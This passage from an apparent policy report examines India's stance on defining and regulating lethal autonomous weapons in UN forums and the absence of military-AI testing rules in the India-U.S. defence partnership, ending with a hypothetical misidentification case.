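Applied together, India's conditions would cover very few weapons. A weapon would have to be designed to kill people, it would have to find, choose and attack them with no human supervising any step, and it could not be an uncrewed vehicle. An automatic gun on a border fence might qualify, but many of the weapons that prompted the debate would not, because they are uncrewed aircraft, vessels or ground vehicles.

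Observers have made a milder version of this complaint about the rolling text. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several worried when the chair restored the word "identify" to the definition, because a state could argue that a person who describes the target in advance has already identified it. To prevent this, the chair added that a weapon still meets the definition if a human sets the target's parameters, but some observers thought this inadequate. India had asked for "identify" in March 2025. It had also asked for "with lethal effect", which the December text did not include.

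India defends a narrow scope partly on grounds of military necessity. It points out that armed forces have used systems with some autonomy for years, and that a broad definition would bring these under new rules. That is a good reason to treat supervised weapons more leniently, but states could do so without excluding them from the definition. The Red Cross approach, for example, would ban some autonomous weapons and limit others.

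India also argues in its paper that new technology could make targeting more precise and reduce civilian deaths. This may be true of some weapons, in which case banning all of them could lead to more deaths. But armies can only know which weapons are more precise by testing them in realistic conditions. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to require testing than to adopt a narrow definition.

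India calls misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups a "grave concern" and wants to address the accountability of governments that help them. It probably has Pakistan in mind, although the paper names no country. Rules for governments cannot stop terrorists directly, but they can limit what governments supply. An instrument that excluded uncrewed vehicles would not cover the drones that such groups could obtain most easily. India also says the GGE should not prejudge the law on state responsibility, which makes it harder to see how the GGE could deal with governments that sponsor terrorism.

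### India's votes in the General Assembly

India has become more favourable to the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS, which the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, considers each autumn.

| Year | Committee result | India's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | Against |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 for | For |
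| 2026 | 163 for | Not confirmed |

In 2023 India voted against the resolution with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. India was stricter about keeping the subject in Geneva than its partner the United States, which supported the resolution. India's remarks before the vote concern only landmines and the arms trade in the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Its reasons for opposing the LAWS resolution are therefore less certain than those for its later votes.

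The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). India abstained, saying that parallel mandates duplicate the GGE's work. It also voted against two introductory paragraphs. In its view, one introduced "contentious concepts" without agreement, and the other referred to human rights law and international criminal law, which are outside the committee's subject. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

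In 2025 India voted in favour. Stop Killer Robots reported 156 votes in favour. India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, without specifying which changes had helped, and abstained on one paragraph because it referred to human rights law. India described the CCW as the appropriate forum in its explanations in both years, so the change of vote may reflect a more acceptable text rather than a new policy.

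How India voted in October 2026 is unconfirmed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters in its headline, but this does not show whether India was one of them.

### The 2026 agreement and the Review Conference

The GGE, including India, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's definition differs from India's in that it depends on what a weapon "is capable of". Before the adoption, in den Bosch told delegates that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose but had not adopted them. A weapon can therefore meet the definition even if its makers did not design it for use against humans.

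The definition may exclude weapons used against targets that people have already picked out. In den Bosch distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon selects, and a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that searches for any enemy radar would fall under the definition, but one sent against a single known group of radars might not.

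Reaching agreement required concessions. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for testing. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Even so, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states that week to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and praised its mix of prohibitions and regulations.

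At the preparatory meeting, India described the agreed elements as "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". It wanted the November Review Conference, where the CCW's parties decide on future work, to endorse them. After that, it wanted the GGE to have enough time to continue deliberating and to let states compare how they apply the elements at home. India also asked the group to consider states' different "security realities" and to avoid parallel mandates.

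Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and joined South Africa and Switzerland in calling for negotiations. The United States took a position closer to India's, asking for several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Lex International, a philanthropic group that funds policy work, had already named India among the "key opponents of negotiations", along with the United States, Russia and Israel. India's request for more deliberation supports this description, although India did not rule out an eventual instrument.

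The Review Conference reached a compromise early on 21 November. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, which most states want but the United States and Russia resist. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may use under regulation.

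India's remarks at the conference are unconfirmed, so its September statement remains the best guide to its position. The outcome gave India much of what it had asked for, since the work stays in the CCW and does not yet have to lead to a binding treaty. But India had also asked for time to deliberate, and the experts must now develop an instrument. India could have blocked that mandate but did not. It can still argue for its exclusions, because the agreed definition allows for future changes, and the instrument will need India's consent if the experts continue to work by consensus.

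## Does the India-U.S. defence partnership contain rules on military AI?

The public texts of the India-U.S. defence partnership contain no standards for testing or reviewing military AI, though the two countries could set them in their own agreements. Outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, India and the United States have not endorsed any common standards of this kind.

### What counts as a rule

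A governance provision is a term in an agreement that obliges the partners to test, review, use or account for military AI in a particular way. It might require them to test a system before using it, review its legality, keep human judgement over the use of force or report incidents. It might also forbid them to pass a system to a force that could not use it lawfully. The commitment can be political, but it must be specific enough for one partner to tell whether the other has kept it.

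Export controls determine who may receive a technology, usually to protect a military or commercial advantage. A buyer could meet every condition of an export licence and still field a badly tested model. Security rules keep secrets from leaking, which also does little to make a model reliable. Neither counts here as a rule on military AI. General praise for "responsible" or "trusted" AI does not count either unless the text says what somebody has to do.

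### What the bilateral texts contain

Rules on military AI are most likely to appear in five documents. Two are the INDUS-X fact sheets, one from iDEX at the launch in June 2023 and one from the Pentagon in February 2024. The third is the statement that Trump and Modi issued in February 2025, which Elie Alhajjar summarises in a chapter of *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (Kuehn and Nandi, 2025). The fourth is the ten-year defence agreement of October 2025, which came with a U.S. Department of War fact sheet titled *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025). The fifth is the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership of February 2026, on which NDTV reported.

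| Text | Nearest wording | What it commits the partners to |
|---|---|---|
| INDUS-X launch, June 2023 | The ministries "intend to explore standardizing certification" | Looking into common certificates for start-ups' products |
| INDUS-X update, February 2024 | A consortium will "explore pathways" to testing facilities | Looking into access to test ranges |
| Leaders' statement, February 2025 | AI infrastructure "with shared safeguards and interoperability" (Alhajjar's summary) | Safeguards for data centres and processors |
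| Ten-year framework, October 2025 | Plans to "share information and facilities for testing and standardization of defense equipment" | Sharing test resources for equipment in general |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | Pro-growth regulation "while maintaining security and trust" (NDTV's summary) | Lighter regulation of AI companies |

The 2023 wording on certification comes closest to a rule on military AI. A common certificate would be a governance provision if it covered an AI model's performance and if neither military could buy the model without it. The fact sheet sets no such condition and gives faster adoption as the purpose. The later texts offer companies and armed forces useful access to test ranges but do not require anyone to test.

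The leaders' statement deals with military AI mainly through the Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance. In Alhajjar's summary, the word "safeguards" appears under a separate technology initiative, TRUST, in connection with a plan to expand India's computing capacity. TRUST also includes a pledge to align export controls. Alhajjar mentions no duty to test or review what the alliance produces.

The 2025 framework also calls for the two militaries to "exchange best practices on employment of common defense equipment". Officers could use these exchanges to discuss how much a crew should trust an AI system, but neither side has to adopt the other's practice. The fact sheet only summarizes the agreement, so the full text could contain other duties.

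Through the AI Opportunity Partnership, India and the U.S. want to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and let companies test, deploy and expand AI products with less oversight, according to NDTV. Most of the text is about commerce, including chips, minerals, data centres and venture capital. The partnership is not a weapons policy, but it makes a strict bilateral standard for military AI less likely in the near future.

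In 2022 the two governments also announced a dialogue on AI in defence, where they could have discussed such a standard. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue ever met under that name, but defence officials did discuss AI in 2023 at a broader meeting, the Advanced Domains Defense Dialogue, which also covered space. No rules from either forum are public. A U.S. Department of War fact sheet on the partnership names INDUS-X and the meetings of foreign and defence ministers as coordination mechanisms. It does not name an AI dialogue, though one could be among the "many other periodic bilateral meetings" it mentions.

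### The argument that there is a governance gap

The case for a gap in the partnership has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Joint work can produce AI-enabled military systems.
2. The two countries have not endorsed a common standard for such systems.
3. Their bilateral agreements do not set one either.
4. Safeguards therefore depend on each country's own rules.

Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability* reports that INDUS-X has begun to help Indian and American firms co-produce autonomous maritime systems for tracking submarines.

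Anand and Nagaich (2026), a retired Indian general and an Indian colonel, write that the world has no consensus on responsible military AI and has left each nation to choose its own principles. This is true of military AI in general, but on autonomous weapons India and the United States both accept the eleven principles of 2019, and both joined the consensus on the Geneva expert group's report in September 2026. Those texts do not cover surveillance models that leave the choice of target to a person, which are the kind of AI the partnership is most clearly developing.

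The best evidence on the bilateral agreements is their own wording. Just Security argues that nobody has fully defined what the partners "can expect of one another" under India's status as a "Major Defense Partner", which the United States granted in 2016, and that this is becoming untenable as they start to develop autonomous systems together. But the article is mainly about access to American chips and does not call for rules on testing or human judgement.

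Little has been written about INDUS-X's lack of AI rules, and we found no article devoted to it. Most writing on U.S.-India AI standards is about civilian technology. In *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, Sharma calls for joint testing facilities for high-risk systems, but the examples are financial algorithms and public services. Of the 16 chapters in Kuehn and Nandi's volume, one, by Katelyn Radack, is about AI in the defence partnership. In the summary of their recommendations, Curtis and colleagues mention AI only in connection with data centres and semiconductors.

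The most detailed proposal for defence is in the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, which SCSP wrote with ORF America and published in February 2026. It recommends joint AI challenges for surveillance and logistics. It also recommends that the two militaries test AI in exercises, including for targeting, and red-team their own systems by attacking them to find weaknesses. The defence recommendation does not require a system to pass these tests before either military uses it. Its stated aims are deterrence, faster adoption in India and new markets for American firms. The Compact also proposes a separate council to align AI standards and help each country recognise the other's certificates.

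### Whether INDUS-X is too early a stage for rules

INDUS-X gives small prizes to early products and does not field weapons, and it would be excessive to demand a full legal review of an underwater modem. But the programme exists to get products into military use. The Carnegie Endowment says the Defense Innovation Unit's task is to speed up the adoption of commercial technology throughout the U.S. military.

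Some decisions are also hard to reverse. A start-up that does not record where its training images came from may be unable to work it out when a navy wants to buy the model. The company could easily keep such records from the beginning. American policy on autonomous weapons already includes an early check, requiring some systems to pass a senior review before formal development starts.

The defender could add that each country's own rules will apply when its military buys a product, but the strength of this argument depends on those rules.

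### India's Trustworthy AI framework

India's main document on military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework. General Anil Chauhan, then head of the armed forces, and Samir Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it on 17 October 2024, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

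The framework is risk-based, so a system's evaluation should depend on how much harm the system could do. Each principle has criteria for judging systems, and accompanying guidelines give developers measures for meeting those criteria during development. According to IndiaAI, a government portal, senior DRDO scientist Suma Varughese said DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework.

This document is more technical than anything India has offered in the international forums, and it would suit a surveillance model as well as a weapon. Its five principles do not include human judgement or accountability, although India calls for both at the UN. The criteria may address them indirectly, for example under transparency, because an operator who can see why a model flagged a ship is better able to disagree with it.

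The larger uncertainty is whether the framework is legally binding. No public order appears to require the Indian forces to reject a system that fails an evaluation. An article on the website of JSA, an Indian law firm, praises India's AI policies but says they are poorly coordinated and suffer from a "lack of legal enforceability". It reports that experts want a regulator for defence AI. India does have a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency, and Gowri (2025) credits them with coordinating plans across the army, navy and air force, which is a different task from stopping a purchase. In October 2026, two years after the launch, the government was still describing its safeguards as under development.

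### American rules on autonomous weapons

The American rules are stricter but apply to fewer systems. The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers these weapons from design to use and binds the American armed forces and the Pentagon's own offices.

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator who wrote to Hegseth about the policy, lists other requirements. Weapons must work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow operators to end an engagement and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons, including some modified existing weapons, before development and again before fielding.

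It is hard to tell how much the senior review has achieved. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Congress has since required notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

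On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised version was public by early December, about three months after the deadline. Gallego fears that the update will weaken testing, because the memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The revision could also improve the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using it to tighten definitions that people often confuse.

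Some senators want to write parts of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Those reports would go to Congress, and India would have no right to see them, even if the incident involved a weapon that both countries use.

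The reply about national rules is therefore strongest for an autonomous weapon that the American military buys. It is weaker for Indian purchases, because the Indian framework may not be binding, and for surveillance software, because the American directive is about weapons. Relying on national rules also lets either government lower its standards without asking the other. Gallego asked Hegseth whether partner countries had received briefings on autonomous weapons located in or passing through their territory.

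### Whether shared rules would slow the partnership

Shared rules could add another approval to a partnership already slowed by paperwork. USIP praised INDUS-X in its first year for "reducing regulatory friction" between the two ministries, and a joint AI review could restore some of that friction. The risk is greatest for start-ups, which may run out of money while they wait for approval.

But differences between national rules also cause delay. If the two militaries do not accept each other's test results, a company has to prove the same thing twice, which is why the 2023 launch document proposed common certificates. Sharma likewise argues that without shared baselines, nobody can evaluate AI models consistently or make them work together across borders. The effect on speed would therefore depend on how the rules were designed. Letting one country use the other's test results could save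 time, but giving each government a veto over the other's purchases would probably cause considerable delay.

Accidents can also slow cooperation. Gallego warns that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians or friendly troops in a partner country, that country might restrict American access to its bases and airspace. He adds that an adversary could try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

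### An example: a surveillance model that cues a strike

Suppose an American company trains a model to recognise hostile boats in satellite and drone images, using mostly pictures from the Pacific. The Indian Navy buys the model for use in the Arabian Sea, where it labels a wooden fishing boat as an armed craft. An officer accepts the label, and an aircraft sinks the boat.

The American directive would not have required anyone to test this model, because it covers only weapon systems and binds the American military, not the Indian Navy. The Indian framework is more relevant, because a robustness test could reveal that the model performs worse on local boats. Anand and Nagaich warn that AI systems often fail when conditions differ even slightly from their training data. But no public rule obliges the Indian Navy to run such a test, so whether it did would depend on its own procedures and its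 contract with the company.

A legal review might also miss the problem. India is not a party to the treaty that requires states to review new weapons, and many governments would not treat surveillance software as a weapon. Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi, who work on AI policy, point out in the Deccan Herald that such reviews were meant for missiles and aircraft, whereas an update can change a model's behaviour without any physical change. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A rule like this could bring the model under review, but the United States has not publicly adopted one.

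India would be accountable for the strike. The law of war requires its commanders to do everything feasible to check a target, and an unexplained label from a model may not be enough. If they failed to check, India would be responsible as a state, and individuals could face discipline or prosecution. If they checked properly and made an honest mistake, the attack might have been lawful despite the deaths. The United States would normally be responsible only if it had knowingly helped India carry out an unlawful attack. The company might have contractual obligations to India, but no public bilateral text requires it or the American government to help investigators understand the error.

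If an Indian company had trained the model and the U.S. Navy had used it, more rules would apply after the strike. The Pentagon has a law-of-war programme and an instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm, and the U.S. Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026) still listed both among its references in June. Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of NSPM-11 says that commanders "remain personally accountable". But the model would still fall outside the directive on autonomous weapons, and American investigators would have no bilateral right to the Indian company's training records.

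A bilateral clause could deal with several of these problems. It could require the supplier to hand over its test results and a description of its training data, and require the user to test the model in the waters where it will operate and again after each major update. Both militaries could keep logs of what the model flagged and how the operator responded, as Vidhi Sharma and Vishnoi recommend for military AI in general. Anand and Nagaich suggest that countries name contact points for incidents, agree on common terms and share their methods of legal review. Their proposal is meant for many countries, but it could be easier to start with two.

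In the fishing-boat case, the Indian Navy would have learned from the supplier's description that the model had been trained on few examples of boats from the Arabian Sea. A local test might then have exposed the error before anyone died. After the strike, a duty to report would have ensured that American crews using the same model were warned, which neither country's present rules guarantee. India would still be legally responsible for its own attack. It would probably also want the clause to be voluntary, as it does with safeguards for autonomous weapons in Geneva, and a navy short of time could then skip the test.
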